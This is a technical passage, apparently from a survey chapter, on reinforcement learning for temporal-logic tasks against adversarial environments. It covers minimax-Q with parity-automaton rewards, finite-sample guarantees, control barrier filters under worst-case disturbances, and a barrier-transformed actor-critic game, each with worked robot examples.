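$$V(s')=\begin{cases}\max_{a'}Q(s',a') & \text{if the agent moves in } s',\\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a') & \text{if the opponent moves in } s',\end{cases}$$

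where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the discount factor $\gamma(s)$ may differ from state to state. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is the minimum on the opponent's turns.

That minimum lowers the learner's estimate of the ledge's value. In normal weather, an ordinary Q-learner averages over the gusts that occur, and a gust one time in a hundred barely lowers its estimate. Minimax-Q gives the opponent's turn the value of the opponent's best move. A gust on the ledge leads to a state worth 0, so stepping onto the ledge is also worth 0, even if the opponent rarely sent a gust there in training. The estimates converge to the value of the game if both players keep trying every action in every state.

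### Why the automaton must not guess

Minimax-Q needs a reward. The rewards for MDPs in the earlier section came from limit-deterministic automata, which can give the wrong answer in a game. Suppose the objective is $\mathbf{FG}\,p$, "eventually always $p$", and the opponent can make $p$ false for one step, once per run. Every run satisfies the formula because $p$ is false for at most one step.

For this formula, the agent jumps to the automaton's final part once, when it guesses that $p$ will hold from then on. After the jump, the automaton rejects as soon as $p$ fails.

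- If the agent guesses before the opponent has broken $p$, the opponent breaks it on the next step and the automaton rejects.
- If the agent waits to see the break before it guesses, the opponent never breaks $p$. The agent never guesses, and the automaton rejects again.

Guessing at a random moment doesn't help, because even an opponent who couldn't see the guess but knew the agent's policy could wait until the agent had almost certainly made it, then make $p$ fail. The learner would therefore assign the game a value of 0 when its true value is 1. In an MDP nobody reacts to the guess, so the agent can wait until it has reached a set of states in which $p$ can no longer fail.

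Guessing at random fails too. For MDPs, Hahn and colleagues built a device that, at a random moment, picks a pair of colours to track. They use a two-state game to show why it fails against an opponent. In the first state, the opponent can repeat a move of colour 3 indefinitely or leave for good. In the second, every move has colour 1. The agent should win either way, because odd colours win in this game and both colours are odd. But the opponent can repeat the first move until the device starts to track colours 2 and 3, and then leave. The device then needs another 3, which never comes, so the opponent wins.

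A deterministic parity automaton avoids this problem because its current state and input determine its next state. Every LTL formula has such an automaton. As in the parity games behind STARs, the highest colour that recurs forever decides the outcome, but in this work odd colours win rather than even ones. For $\mathbf{FG}\,p$, the automaton gives colour 1 to each step where $p$ holds and colour 2 to each step where it fails. If $p$ fails only once, colour 2 appears once and only colour 1 recurs, so the automaton accepts.

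### A reward for each colour

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, turn these colours into rewards. An earlier method from the same group, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), used a Rabin automaton with separate rewards for each pair, and was not certain to find the best policy if there was more than one pair. The parity version has no pairs to choose between. If the automaton has $\kappa$ colours, numbered from 0, and $C(s)$ is the colour of product state $s$, then

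$$R(s)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\kappa-C(s)} & \text{if } C(s) \text{ is odd},\\ 0 & \text{if } C(s) \text{ is even},\end{cases}\qquad \gamma(s)=1-\varepsilon^{\kappa-C(s)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Higher colours bring larger rewards if they are odd, and heavier discounting whether they are odd or even.

For $\mathbf{FG}\,p$ there are three colours, counting an unused 0. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a step where $p$ holds gives a reward of 0.0001 and discounts the future by 0.9999, so a run where $p$ never fails has a return of 1. A step where $p$ fails gives no reward and discounts the future by 0.99. A run with one failure therefore has a return of at least 0.99, while a run with a failure every ten steps has a return of about 0.08. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the first return approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.

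The general proof follows the same idea. Once both players have fixed policies that depend only on the product state, the run eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. Suppose the highest colour in that set is odd and earns $r$ on each visit, with $n$ other states between visits on average. Each of those states discounts the future by at most $\varepsilon r$, so a state with the highest colour has a value of at least

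$$\frac{1}{1+n\varepsilon(1-r)},$$

which approaches 1. If the highest colour is even, the value is at most $n\varepsilon$, which approaches 0. The return therefore approaches the satisfaction probability. As with the rewards for MDPs, below some threshold for $\varepsilon$ a policy that maximises the worst-case return also maximises the worst-case satisfaction probability. Minimax-Q converges to such a policy because every discount factor is below 1. The threshold again depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

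Hahn and colleagues use the same powers of $\varepsilon$ as probabilities. A transition of colour $i$ ends the run with probability $\varepsilon^{\kappa-i}$, in success if $i$ is odd and in failure if it is even. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The expected return is the same as in Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, but the reward comes all at once and very rarely rather than in small, regular amounts.

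The opponent also uses the automaton's memory. In one example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot at a charging station has to satisfy

$$(\mathbf{FG}\,\mathit{working}\wedge\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{charging})\vee\mathbf{FG}\,\mathit{charging}.$$

The opponent can switch the robot off or move it to a workspace with no charger, and the robot can undo either. If the opponent always switches it off, the robot never leaves the charger and satisfies the second half of the objective. If the opponent always moves it, the robot keeps working and returning to charge, which satisfies the first half. If the opponent alternates between the two tactics, the robot satisfies neither half. A designer who tested the robot against each tactic separately would see no failures.

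### The ledge with two gusts in any three steps

Suppose the opponent may send at most two gusts in any three steps, and the robot has the endless delivery job $\varphi_{\text{again}}$. The game state must record whether there was a gust in each of the last two steps, because two gusts in a row must be followed by a calm step. There are 14 positions and four possible gust histories. If the robot has three moves in each position, there are four kinds of turn, one for the robot and one for the opponent after each of the robot's moves. That makes 224 game states, or 896 with the four automaton states, compared with 56 in the original product. Adding the opponent's turns and this modest limit on gusts therefore makes the table 16 times as large, although some of its states are unreachable.

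If the robot waits for two gusts before stepping onto the ledge, its first step is sure to be calm, but the crossing takes three steps and the opponent can send a gust on the second. On the detour, the opponent can delay each delivery to at most 30 steps. The automaton needs two colours, 1 for "round complete" and 0 for everything else. The learner's values approach the true ones as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

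| Opponent | $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case return, ledge | Worst-case return, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gusts in any three steps | 0.01 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Two gusts in any three steps | 0.001 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Two gusts in any three steps | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.997 |
| True satisfaction probability | – | 0 | 1 |
| A gust for every step | any | 0 | 0 |

The learner takes the detour at every setting against the limited opponent, and no sequence of permitted gusts can stop the deliveries. This guarantee covers liveness as well as safety, and the robot doesn't need a shield or estimates of the transition probabilities.

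In the last row, both returns are exactly 0, so the learner's choice between a wreck and a delay depends on its initial estimates or on how it breaks ties. A designer should rank the requirements here instead of joining them into one formula. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, do this for MDPs. Their learner first maximises the probability of safety, then the probability of satisfying the LTL formula, and then an ordinary reward. They warn that a single combined formula can greatly reduce the probability of safety. Their proof does not cover games, but a designer could train minimax-Q on $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ alone. The detour would then have value 1 and the ledge value 0, even against endless gusts.

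### Grids, a robot arm, and cops and robbers

The rewards for low colours can be extremely small. With seven colours and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the discount factor for colour 0 is $1-10^{-14}$, which would make learning impractically slow. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore start as if there were only one colour and treat all higher colours as the highest one in use. Each visit to a state whose colour is not yet in use has a small chance of adding that colour. A colour that keeps recurring eventually comes into use, and the convergence result still holds.

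They tested this method, which they call lazy colour generation, in three small grids. The robot had to avoid a danger zone and either settle in a workspace while repeatedly visiting a charger and an assigned region, or settle at a charger. The automaton had five colours. After seeing each move, the opponent could leave it alone, divert it to a chosen side with probability 0.2, or make it veer to each side with probability 0.1. For the tests, a model checker computed the best possible opponent from a full model of the game.

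| What the robot had to learn | All colours from the start | Lazy colour generation | Hahn and colleagues' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at a charger it cannot leave | learned | learned almost as fast | poor |
| Settle at a charger in the workspace | needed about $10^8$ steps | much faster | no success in $10^9$ steps |
| Alternate between two cells, avoiding danger | slow progress | clearly the best | no success |

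In the second grid, the winning colour was 1, so Hahn and colleagues' scheme gave a reward with a probability of only $10^{-8}$ per step. A further variant, in which the agent commits to a single odd colour, was the fastest in that grid but failed in the third, because the opponent could make the robot switch between situations that required different colours. Guessing automata fail for the same reason.

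In continuous versions of the grids, neural networks replaced the table. The robot moved 1 unit per step, and the opponent could push or pull it by up to 2 units when it was in line with a central obstacle. In the first two environments, all three of Bozkurt and colleagues' variants found an optimal policy after about a million steps, whereas Hahn and colleagues' method performed poorly until about ten million. These results are weaker evidence than those from the grids because the test opponent was hand-written, episodes lasted only 100 steps, and the convergence theorem does not cover neural networks.

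An earlier version of the paper, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), describes a simulated robot arm that had to touch a green ball and a blue ball repeatedly without touching a red one. The arm learned reasonable policies after about 0.7 million steps and nearly optimal ones after about 1.4 million. The opponent chose the red ball's place from five random positions, but only once, before the arm moved, so the arm learned to cope with a badly placed obstacle rather than a persistent adversary.

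Hahn and colleagues tested their rewards on 14 games with up to 99,241 states. In one, a cop chases a robber around a small graph. If the robber has to move on every turn, the cop can always catch it, and the learner estimated the cop's probability of winning at 0.99. If the robber may also stand still, it can escape forever, and that probability drops to 0. A model that left out the option to stand still would therefore make an impossible task look certain to succeed. If moves succeed only half the time, the cop can again win with probability 1, because the robber eventually has a run of bad luck.

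They also checked each learned policy with a model checker. In 13 of the games, the policy's probability of meeting its objective was within 0.01 of the best possible. In the remaining game, where two robots share a grid of 45,784 states, the learner estimated this probability at 1, but the true worst-case value was 0.94. Training took 17 minutes for that game and less than 15 seconds for each of the others. A learner's estimate therefore doesn't guarantee how well its policy will perform, even when the model fully includes the opponent.

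More recent work has sped up learning from LTL, but not against opponents. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) gives robots smoother feedback by letting the automaton be partly in several states at once, and reports up to twice the returns achieved with earlier rewards. The method uses limit-deterministic automata, so it would need a different automaton to handle a game.

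### Who plays the opponent in training?

The algorithm of Bozkurt and colleagues chooses both players' actions while it learns. At first both players move at random, and later each mostly plays the best move it has found so far. The algorithm is model-free in the sense that it doesn't require known or estimated transition probabilities. The user must still list the opponent's actions and be able to carry them out on demand, which is easy in a simulator but impossible when the opponent is real wind.

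A real adversary could not take over this role. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) explain why in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, using a game that begins on the opponent's turn. One of the opponent's actions takes the agent straight to its target. The opponent always picks this action during training and never picks it afterwards, so the agent must then play parts of the game it has never seen. A wind that blew the robot gently to B on every practice trip would have the same effect. No learning algorithm can overcome this, so guarantees for games assume that the two sides cooperate during exploration and compete only afterwards.

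The robot is also unprotected during training. If an unlimited opponent moves at random and sends a gust half the time, seven out of eight straight crossings of the ledge end in a fall. That rises to every crossing as the opponent improves. A shield computed against the same opponent would prevent these falls, but computing it requires the model that the learner was meant to do without.

### Guarantees after finitely many steps

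Minimax-Q finds the right policy only in the limit. An MDP is a game in which the opponent has no choices, so the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues also applies to stochastic games. A finite-sample guarantee therefore needs extra assumptions.

Wen and Topcu (2022), in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Adversarial Environments With Temporal Logic Specifications*, obtain a finite-sample guarantee under two restrictions. The formula must have a deterministic Büchi automaton, as $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ does but $\mathbf{FG}\,p$ does not, and the agent must be able to satisfy it with probability 1 against every opponent. The agent also maximises an ordinary discounted reward, such as one for low energy use. Wen and Topcu prove that a policy that depends only on the current state can satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn a reward as close as desired to the best possible.

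The reward can only approach the optimum because delaying the task may always earn slightly more. If the robot earned rewards for resting at A, it could improve any policy by delivering slightly less often, but it would violate the formula if it stopped delivering.

Their algorithm, first presented in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications*, builds on R-MAX, which assumes that rarely tried actions give the highest reward, so the agent tries them. With a chosen probability, it finds a nearly optimal policy of this kind after a limited amount of learning. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method requires advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. As Bozkurt and colleagues point out, it uses this knowledge to compute the winning states first. Sampling is then needed only for the discounted reward,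 which distant events barely affect. With endless gusts on the detour, no policy satisfies $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ with probability 1, so the method does not apply.

Asadi and colleagues require less knowledge of the game but restrict the goal to reaching a target. The designer supplies a number $L$ that limits how long success takes. Whatever policy the opponent follows, the agent must have a best reply that reaches the target within $L$ steps on average, counting only the runs that reach it. The learner can then ignore everything after about $2(L+1)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the permitted error. Each player runs its own algorithm and sees only the states in which it moves. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of samples they need grows as

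$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,L^7}{\eta^{10}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This is polynomial, which was the aim, but it is far too large to use as a training budget. For a single delivery against the limited opponent, with 224 states, three actions, $L=30$ and a permitted error of 0.1, the expression comes to about $7\times10^{27}$. Learning may need far fewer samples in practice, but the theorem does not promise it.

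### The cost of expecting the worst

A policy trained for the worst case may do poorly when nobody attacks. Suppose the detour includes a lift that breaks down on half of all trips. In normal weather, a single delivery succeeds with probability 0.970 by the ledge and 0.5 by the detour. Against an opponent with a single gust, the probabilities are 0 and 0.5, so minimax-Q takes the detour. It would do so even if the lift worked only once in a thousand trips, because any positive probability is better than 0. In normal weather, taking the detour loses almost half the deliveries that would have succeeded by the ledge.

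Bozkurt and colleagues accept that such policies may be conservative, but argue that a policy tuned to a weaker opponent can drop to a satisfaction probability of zero as soon as the opponent plays well, while the worst-case probability is a lower bound against any opponent. This is convincing for the original lift, which fails on one trip in twenty, because taking the detour lowers the satisfaction probability by only 2 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 95 under attack.

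With the worse lift, the choice depends on how likely an attack is. If an opponent appeared on a fraction $q$ of trips, the ledge would succeed with probability $0.970(1-q)$, and the detour would be better only if $q$ were above about 0.48. But an adversary who can watch the robot will not keep $q$ fixed, because attacking becomes more worthwhile once the robot starts to rely on the ledge.

Limiting the modeled opponent to what the real one can do is a more reliable way to make the policy less cautious. If the opponent can raise the chance of a gust to at most 0.05 per step, the ledge is worth 0.857 in the worst case. Minimax-Q then chooses the ledge over the detour with the worse lift, but still chooses the detour if it has the better lift. As with a shield, this protects the robot only if the real opponent stays within the limit.

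## Barrier functions and a worst-case input in continuous time

Unlike an opponent in a turn-based game, a real gust pushes on the robot at the same time as its motors push back, and the robot's position changes continuously. Control engineers describe such systems with differential equations and often use a barrier function, which is a function of the state, to keep them inside a safe region. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists barrier functions and Lyapunov functions as the two most common certificates in control theory. A Lyapunov function resembles a measure of energy and shows that a system is stable if its value keeps falling.

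### Correcting an action as little as possible

The usual model is

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state $x$, $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $g$ describes the effect of the control input $u$. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is at least 0 inside the safe region and negative outside it, such as the robot's distance from an edge. It is a control barrier function if some input always satisfies

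$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The distance from the edge may shrink, but the permitted speed falls in proportion to the distance that remains. A system that obeys this rule has $h$ of at least $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$ at time $t$, where $h_0\ge0$ is the starting value, so it never leaves the safe region.

A barrier filter applies this rule to a learner by adding the smallest correction that makes the learner's proposed input satisfy the inequality. The filter finds this correction by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. The filter plays the same role as a post-posed shield but uses the equations of motion instead of a finite abstraction.

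*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) derives the safe region from a formula's automaton. Suppose an agent must not enter region 3 before it has visited region 1 or 2. In the automaton's first state, entering region 3 leads to a trap state, from which the automaton can never accept. The filter therefore forbids region 3 until the agent has visited region 1 or 2. The filter's quadratic program also includes a Lyapunov function that pulls the agent towards the nearest region that would advance the automaton. The reward comes from the trajectory's margin.

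The experiment used a simulated wheeled robot that had to visit region 1 or 2 and then region 3 without leaving a channel. Two obstacles moved nearby according to rules the robot was not given. With the barrier filter, the robot never left the channel during training. Without it, the robot gradually learned to leave less often, but some policies relied on going outside to get round an obstacle. In 20 test runs with the filter always on, these policies tended to get stuck at the border and succeeded less often than policies trained with the filter.

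The filter did not prevent collisions with the obstacles. In one run without a learner, the Lyapunov function drew the robot toward a goal outside the channel, the filter stopped the robot at the border, and an obstacle hit it there. Neither function modeled the obstacles' motion. The guarantee covers only the dangers in the model, as with a shield whose abstraction omits gusts.

### A push stronger than the motors

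To include an adversary, let $x$ be the robot's distance from the edge in metres, and suppose that

$$\dot x=u+v,\qquad |u|\le1,\qquad |v|\le\lambda,$$

where $v$ is the adversary's push and $\lambda$ its greatest strength. Both inputs are speeds in metres per second. The robot must keep $x$ at or above 0. With $h(x)=x$ and $\alpha=1$, a filter that ignores the adversary requires $u\ge-x$. A filter that allows for the worst push requires

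$$u\ge\lambda-x.$$

At the edge, this requires $u\ge\lambda$, which is possible only if $\lambda$ is at most 1. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps trying to move towards the edge and the adversary keeps pushing it in that direction.

| Strength of the push $\lambda$ | Filter that ignores the adversary | Filter that allows for the worst push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never crosses the edge | Never crosses the edge |
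| 0.5 | Crosses and settles towards −0.5 | Never crosses the edge |
| 1 | Crosses and settles towards −1 | Never crosses the edge |
| 1.2 | Crosses and keeps going | No permitted input below 0.2 metres, then crosses |

In the second and third rows, the filter keeps the robot safe with probability 1 even if the adversary pushes at full strength forever. It corrects the pushes as they happen, whereas a path with a fixed margin of safety eventually fails under endless uncorrected pushes.

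In the last row, the robot fails because it lacks control authority, the power to influence the system strongly enough, and not because of the filter. Even if it always walks away from the edge at full speed, it loses 0.2 metres every second, so it falls within 5 seconds if it starts 1 metre away and within 50 seconds if it starts 10 metres away. A different barrier function or a better learner would not change this. The adversary has to be persistent to exploit the weakness. If it could push for only 2 seconds in the whole run, it would gain at most 0.4 metres, and a robot that started 1 metre away could survive.

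### Enough time to arrive

A formula with deadlines also needs control authority, because a robot that can barely resist the wind makes little progress against it. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, build this into a barrier filter for signal temporal logic. Their barrier function measures spare time. For a single target it is

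$$b=\tau-\frac{d+w\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $d$ the distance to the target, $w$ the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the strongest disturbance. The formula assumes that the target flees and that the disturbance always opposes the robot.

Suppose a robot has 30 seconds to reach a charger 10 metres away, its top speed is 1 metre per second, and wind can slow it by up to 0.5 metres per second. If the charger stands still, the robot needs at most 20 seconds, leaving 10 to spare. If the charger can move at 0.1 metres per second, the worst-case distance is 13 metres and the spare time falls to 4 seconds. If the wind can instead slow the robot by 0.8 metres per second, reaching even a stationary charger could take 50 seconds, so the robot is not guaranteed to arrive in time. The condition on authority appears in the denominator,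 which is positive only if the robot's top speed exceeds the strongest disturbance.

For several targets, the method finds an order of visits that leaves enough time for all of them. The learner then pursues its own reward until the spare time runs low, when the filter steers it towards the next target. In one test, a robot had to visit either of two moving chargers within every 90 time steps, and it did so in 99.56 per cent of training episodes. In a harder test, with two randomly moving targets and a moving charger, the rate was 95.2 per cent. Yüksel and colleagues attribute most failures to slightly late arrivals. When the motors cannot satisfy the inequality, the program relaxes it by $\epsilon$, and a theorem limits the delay to $\epsilon/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ has the same role as $\alpha$. The program sets $\epsilon$ during the run, so a designer does not know this limit in advance.

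Both tests used random disturbances, not a persistent adversary, which would expose a weakness. The spare time accounts for the worst disturbance, but the inequality that the program enforces does not. When the spare time reaches 0, the program may therefore choose an input that is only just sufficient without wind, and a wind that always opposes the robot then makes it late. Adding the worst disturbance to the inequality, as in the edge example, would prevent this.

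### Dividing a formula into journeys

Sun and Vamvoudakis put the adversary at the centre of the method. Their system has the form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+k(x)v,\qquad |u|\le\lambda_1,\qquad |v|\le\lambda_2,$$

where $u$ is the control input and $v$ the adversarial input. The controller has to satisfy a temporal logic formula and bring the system to a stable resting point while the adversary tries to push it out of the safe region.

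The first step is to split the formula into simpler problems. Take

$$\mathbf{F}p_2\wedge(\neg p_2\,\mathbf{U}\,p_1)\wedge\mathbf{G}\neg p_3,$$

which requires a visit to region $p_1$, then a visit to $p_2$, and no visit to $p_3$ at any time. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ do not overlap, the automaton has only one path from its initial state to acceptance. Each step along this path becomes a two-point boundary value problem, which asks for a route between a given start and a given end. The first route runs from the initial state to $p_1$ and has to avoid $p_2$ and $p_3$. The second runs from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and has to avoid only $p_3$.

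Sun and Vamvoudakis make this division by hand. For an automaton with many paths, they suggest estimating the length of each step and finding the shortest path. The choice does not respond to the adversary, so the controller cannot switch paths if the adversary blocks the chosen one and leaves another open. A finite path also cannot express a recurring goal such as $\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{atA}\wedge\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{atB}$. The method could guide one delivery, but endless deliveries would need a path that loops.

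For each journey, the safe region must also be the set of states that satisfy a list of inequalities $c_i\le a_i^{\top}x+r_i\le C_i$, so it has flat sides and no holes or dents. A straight corridor fits this description, but the space around an obstacle usually does not, so the designer would have to cut that space into suitable pieces first.

### Moving the walls to infinity

Within each journey, a change of coordinates takes the place of the filter. If a quantity $p$ must stay between $c$ and $C$, with $c<0<C$, the barrier transformation replaces it with

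$$s=\log\frac{C\,(c-p)}{c\,(C-p)}.$$

For limits of −1 and 1, this sends 0 to 0, 0.9 to 2.94, 0.99 to 5.29 and 0.999 to 7.60. The walls themselves lie at infinity. As long as $s$ remains finite, $p$ has not reached a limit, so a problem with walls becomes a problem without any. The transformed system has the same form as before,

$$\dot s=F(s)+G(s)u+H(s)v.$$

However, the transformation does not make the controller stronger. With limits of −1 and 1, it multiplies the effect of both inputs by $2/(1-p^2)$, which is about 10.5 at $p=0.9$ and about 100 at $p=0.99$. If $\dot p=u+v$ and the adversary can push at 1.2 against the controller's 1, the adversary can move $p$ from 0 to a limit within 5 seconds, and the transformed coordinate $s$ reaches infinity in the same time.

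*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen even without an adversary. Its example is the system $\dot x=x+x^2u$ with limits of −0.5 and 0.5 and the controller $u=-x$. From any starting point except 0, the original system moves towards −1 or 1 and crosses one of the limits on the way. The transformed system escapes to infinity in finite time. The paper proves that the two systems match as long as the transformed trajectory exists for all time. A designer who uses the transformation therefore still has to prove that $s$ stays bounded under adversarial inputs.

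### A cost with two players

Sun and Vamvoudakis turn each journey into a zero-sum game over the cost

$$J=\int_0^{\infty}\big(Q(s)+\Theta(u)-\Phi(v)\big)\,dt.$$

The controller minimises $J$ and the adversary maximises it. $Q(s)$ grows as the transformed state gets larger, $\Theta(u)$ charges the controller for its effort, and $\Phi(v)$ charges the adversary for its own. The effort charges have a special shape,

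$$\Theta(u)=2\gamma_1\lambda_1\int_0^u\tanh^{-1}(z/\lambda_1)\,dz,$$

and $\Phi$ has the same shape with $\gamma_2$ and $\lambda_2$. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and the marginal cost becomes infinite at the limit. Neither player therefore wants to exceed its limit.

Let $V(s)$ be the value function, the cost of the rest of the run when both sides play optimally from $s$. The best inputs are then

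$$u^*=-\lambda_1\tanh\Big(\frac{G^{\top}\nabla V}{2\lambda_1\gamma_1}\Big),\qquad v^*=\lambda_2\tanh\Big(\frac{H^{\top}\nabla V}{2\lambda_2\gamma_2}\Big),$$

where $\nabla V$ is the slope of the value function. The controller pushes down the slope and the adversary pushes up it. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the inputs respect their limits automatically. If the expression in brackets is 0.5, a player uses 46 per cent of its strength, and if it is 2, the player uses 96 per cent.

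### Learning with a critic and two actors

Finding $V$ exactly means solving a nonlinear partial differential equation, which is rarely possible. Sun and Vamvoudakis approximate it with a critic, a weighted sum $\hat W_c^{\top}\phi(s)$ of fixed functions such as polynomials. If the critic were exact, the cost at each moment would equal the rate at which the remaining cost falls. The learner therefore measures the error

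$$e_c=Q(s)+\Theta(u)-\Phi(v)+\hat W_c^{\top}\nabla\phi(s)\,\big(F(s)+G(s)u+H(s)v\big)$$

and adjusts the weights to reduce its square. Two actors, each with its own weights, produce the control input and the adversarial input. The learner moves each actor towards the input that the current critic recommends. It updates all three together while the system runs. The controller uses its actor rather than the critic's recommendation because applying the recommendation directly would not guarantee stability during learning.

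These rules contain the functions $F$, $G$ and $H$, so the designer has to know the equations of motion and how the adversary's input enters them. The method learns a strategy for a game with known dynamics, whereas minimax Q-learning does not require the transition probabilities.

The first of two theorems states that the critic's weights end up within some bounded distance of the ideal ones and stay there, provided that the training signal is persistently exciting. This means that over every time window of some fixed length, the signal varies enough in every direction to reveal all the weights. The condition conflicts with the task, because a system that settles at its target stops producing varied data. Engineers often perturb the input to keep the data varied, but near a wall this uses up control authority that the controller may need against the adversary.

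The second theorem states that the whole closed-loop system is eventually bounded if the signal is persistently exciting and the critic uses enough functions. The paper omits the proof for lack of space and refers to a longer version. Even if the proof is correct, the theorem gives no figure for the final bound, so it does not show that the system enters the target region, as an "eventually" formula requires. It also assumes that the adversarial input comes from the learned actor, but a real adversary may choose different inputs.

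### What the value function has to assume

The stated conditions require only that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be positive, not that the controller be stronger than the adversary. The edge example shows that no controller can succeed if $\lambda_2 > \lambda_1$ and both inputs act in the same way, so some other assumption must exclude this case.

The likely candidate is the assumption that a differentiable value function exists, which is positive everywhere except at the target. The simplest system makes it possible to check. Let $\dot p=u+v$ with walls at −1 and 1 and the target at 0, and let $w$ be the slope of the value function with respect to $p$. Substituting the best inputs into the equation for $V$ gives

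$$Q(s)=2\gamma_1\lambda_1^2\ln\cosh\frac{w}{2\gamma_1\lambda_1}-2\gamma_2\lambda_2^2\ln\cosh\frac{w}{2\gamma_2\lambda_2}.$$

For a steep slope, the right-hand side is roughly $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)|w|$ plus a constant. If $Q$ grows without limit towards the walls, as $s^2$ does, the right-hand side must too, which is possible only if $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$. If the adversary is at least as strong as the controller, no slope satisfies the equation near the walls, so no value function exists for the whole safe region.

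The result in this example therefore depends on the assumption that the value function exists. This is logically sound but helps a designer little, because comparing two motor strengths is much easier than checking whether an unknown function exists. The learning rules also produce weights whether or not it exists. Moreover, the approximation has to hold only in some set of states. A small penalty on the controller's effort and a large one on the adversary's can produce a value function near the target even when $\lambda_2>\lambda_1$. The result then holds until the adversary pushes the system out of that set.

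### An adversary that does not count the cost

The penalty $\Phi(v)$ is also a problem, even when the controller is stronger, because it makes the modelled adversary limit its effort. A persistent adversary that only wants to cause a violation has no reason to do so.

Take $\lambda_1=1$, $\lambda_2=0.5$, $\gamma_1=1$, $\gamma_2=2$ and $Q(s)=s^2$. The equation above then simplifies to $s^2=\ln\cosh(w/2)$, with the best inputs

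$$u^*=-\tanh(w/2),\qquad v^*=0.5\tanh(w/2).$$

The controller always pushes twice as hard as the modelled adversary, so the system moves steadily towards its target. Close to the target, the slope is gentle and the controller pushes only weakly. If a real adversary pushes outwards at a constant 0.5, a system that starts farther out than $p=0.19$ comes to rest at that point, where the controller's push is also 0.5. The modelled adversary would have pushed at only 0.25 there.

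| Adversary's behaviour | Stays between the walls | Gets within 0.1 of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Best input according to the cost | yes | yes |
| Constant outward push of 0.5 | yes | no |

The safety part still holds, because the controller's push exceeds 0.5 everywhere between $p=0.19$ and the wall. The liveness part fails if the target region has a radius of 0.1. A controller that pushed at full strength until it arrived would reach the region despite the adversary, so the cost function causes the failure, rather than a lack of control authority. A designer could reduce the gap by giving $Q$ more weight, which makes the controller push harder near the target.

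### The oscillator test

Sun and Vamvoudakis tested the method on a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1+0.5(1-x_2^2)x_2+x_1(u+v).$$

The formula required the system to visit two small discs while staying inside a polygon given by $-0.2\le x_2\le0.5$ and $-1.9\le4x_1+x_2\le0.2$. The critic used polynomials up to sixth order. In the reported run, the system visited both discs and stayed inside the polygon. The adversarial input pushed it towards the boundary several times, but the control input brought it back. According to the paper, an earlier optimal control method, which does not include the walls, could not guarantee safety, and the adversarial input made matters worse.

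This shows that the method can work, but the test is mild. The paper gives neither $\lambda_1$ nor $\lambda_2$ for the run, so we cannot tell how strong the adversary was. It shows only one trajectory, against the adversary that the method learned. The two inputs also enter the equation only as a sum multiplied by $x_1$, so a controller with the higher limit could cancel any adversarial input exactly.

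Many real disturbances don't enter this way. Suppose a gust changes a robot's position directly, while its motors can only change its speed. If the robot is at the edge, the gust pushes it over before even a very powerful motor can build up speed. The robot would be safe only if it were already moving away from the edge. The general model of Sun and Vamvoudakis excludes this case because the control and the disturbance both enter only the last equation of a chain.

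The polygon also contains states from which the system cannot stay inside it. At $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0.15$, neither input has any effect, because $x_1$ multiplies both. There, $4x_1+x_2$ is 0.05 below its limit, and the system's own motion raises it at a rate of about 0.67, so the system leaves the polygon in less than a tenth of a time unit. Even a control input of 10 would hardly slow it, because $x_1$ is still close to 0 when it crosses. The transformed coordinates are finite at this starting point even though it is unsafe. The safety game for a shield would remove such states from the winning region. Here the existence of the value function has to exclude them, and the designer gets no list of them.

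### Are earlier barrier methods worse?

Sun and Vamvoudakis make four criticisms of earlier work. Methods based on barrier Lyapunov functions did not account for motor limits. Some control barrier methods train neural networks on trajectories that a filter has corrected, and these networks may fail from starting points outside the training data. A filter's inequality can become infeasible, meaning no permitted input satisfies it. Methods that handle worst-case disturbances in linear systems rely on a backup controller, which interrupts exploration without guiding the learner.

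Their method answers the first and last points, because its cost function includes the motors' limits and safety shapes the policy during learning instead of overriding it. Its advantage regarding training data is less clear, because its critic is also accurate only where its approximation holds.

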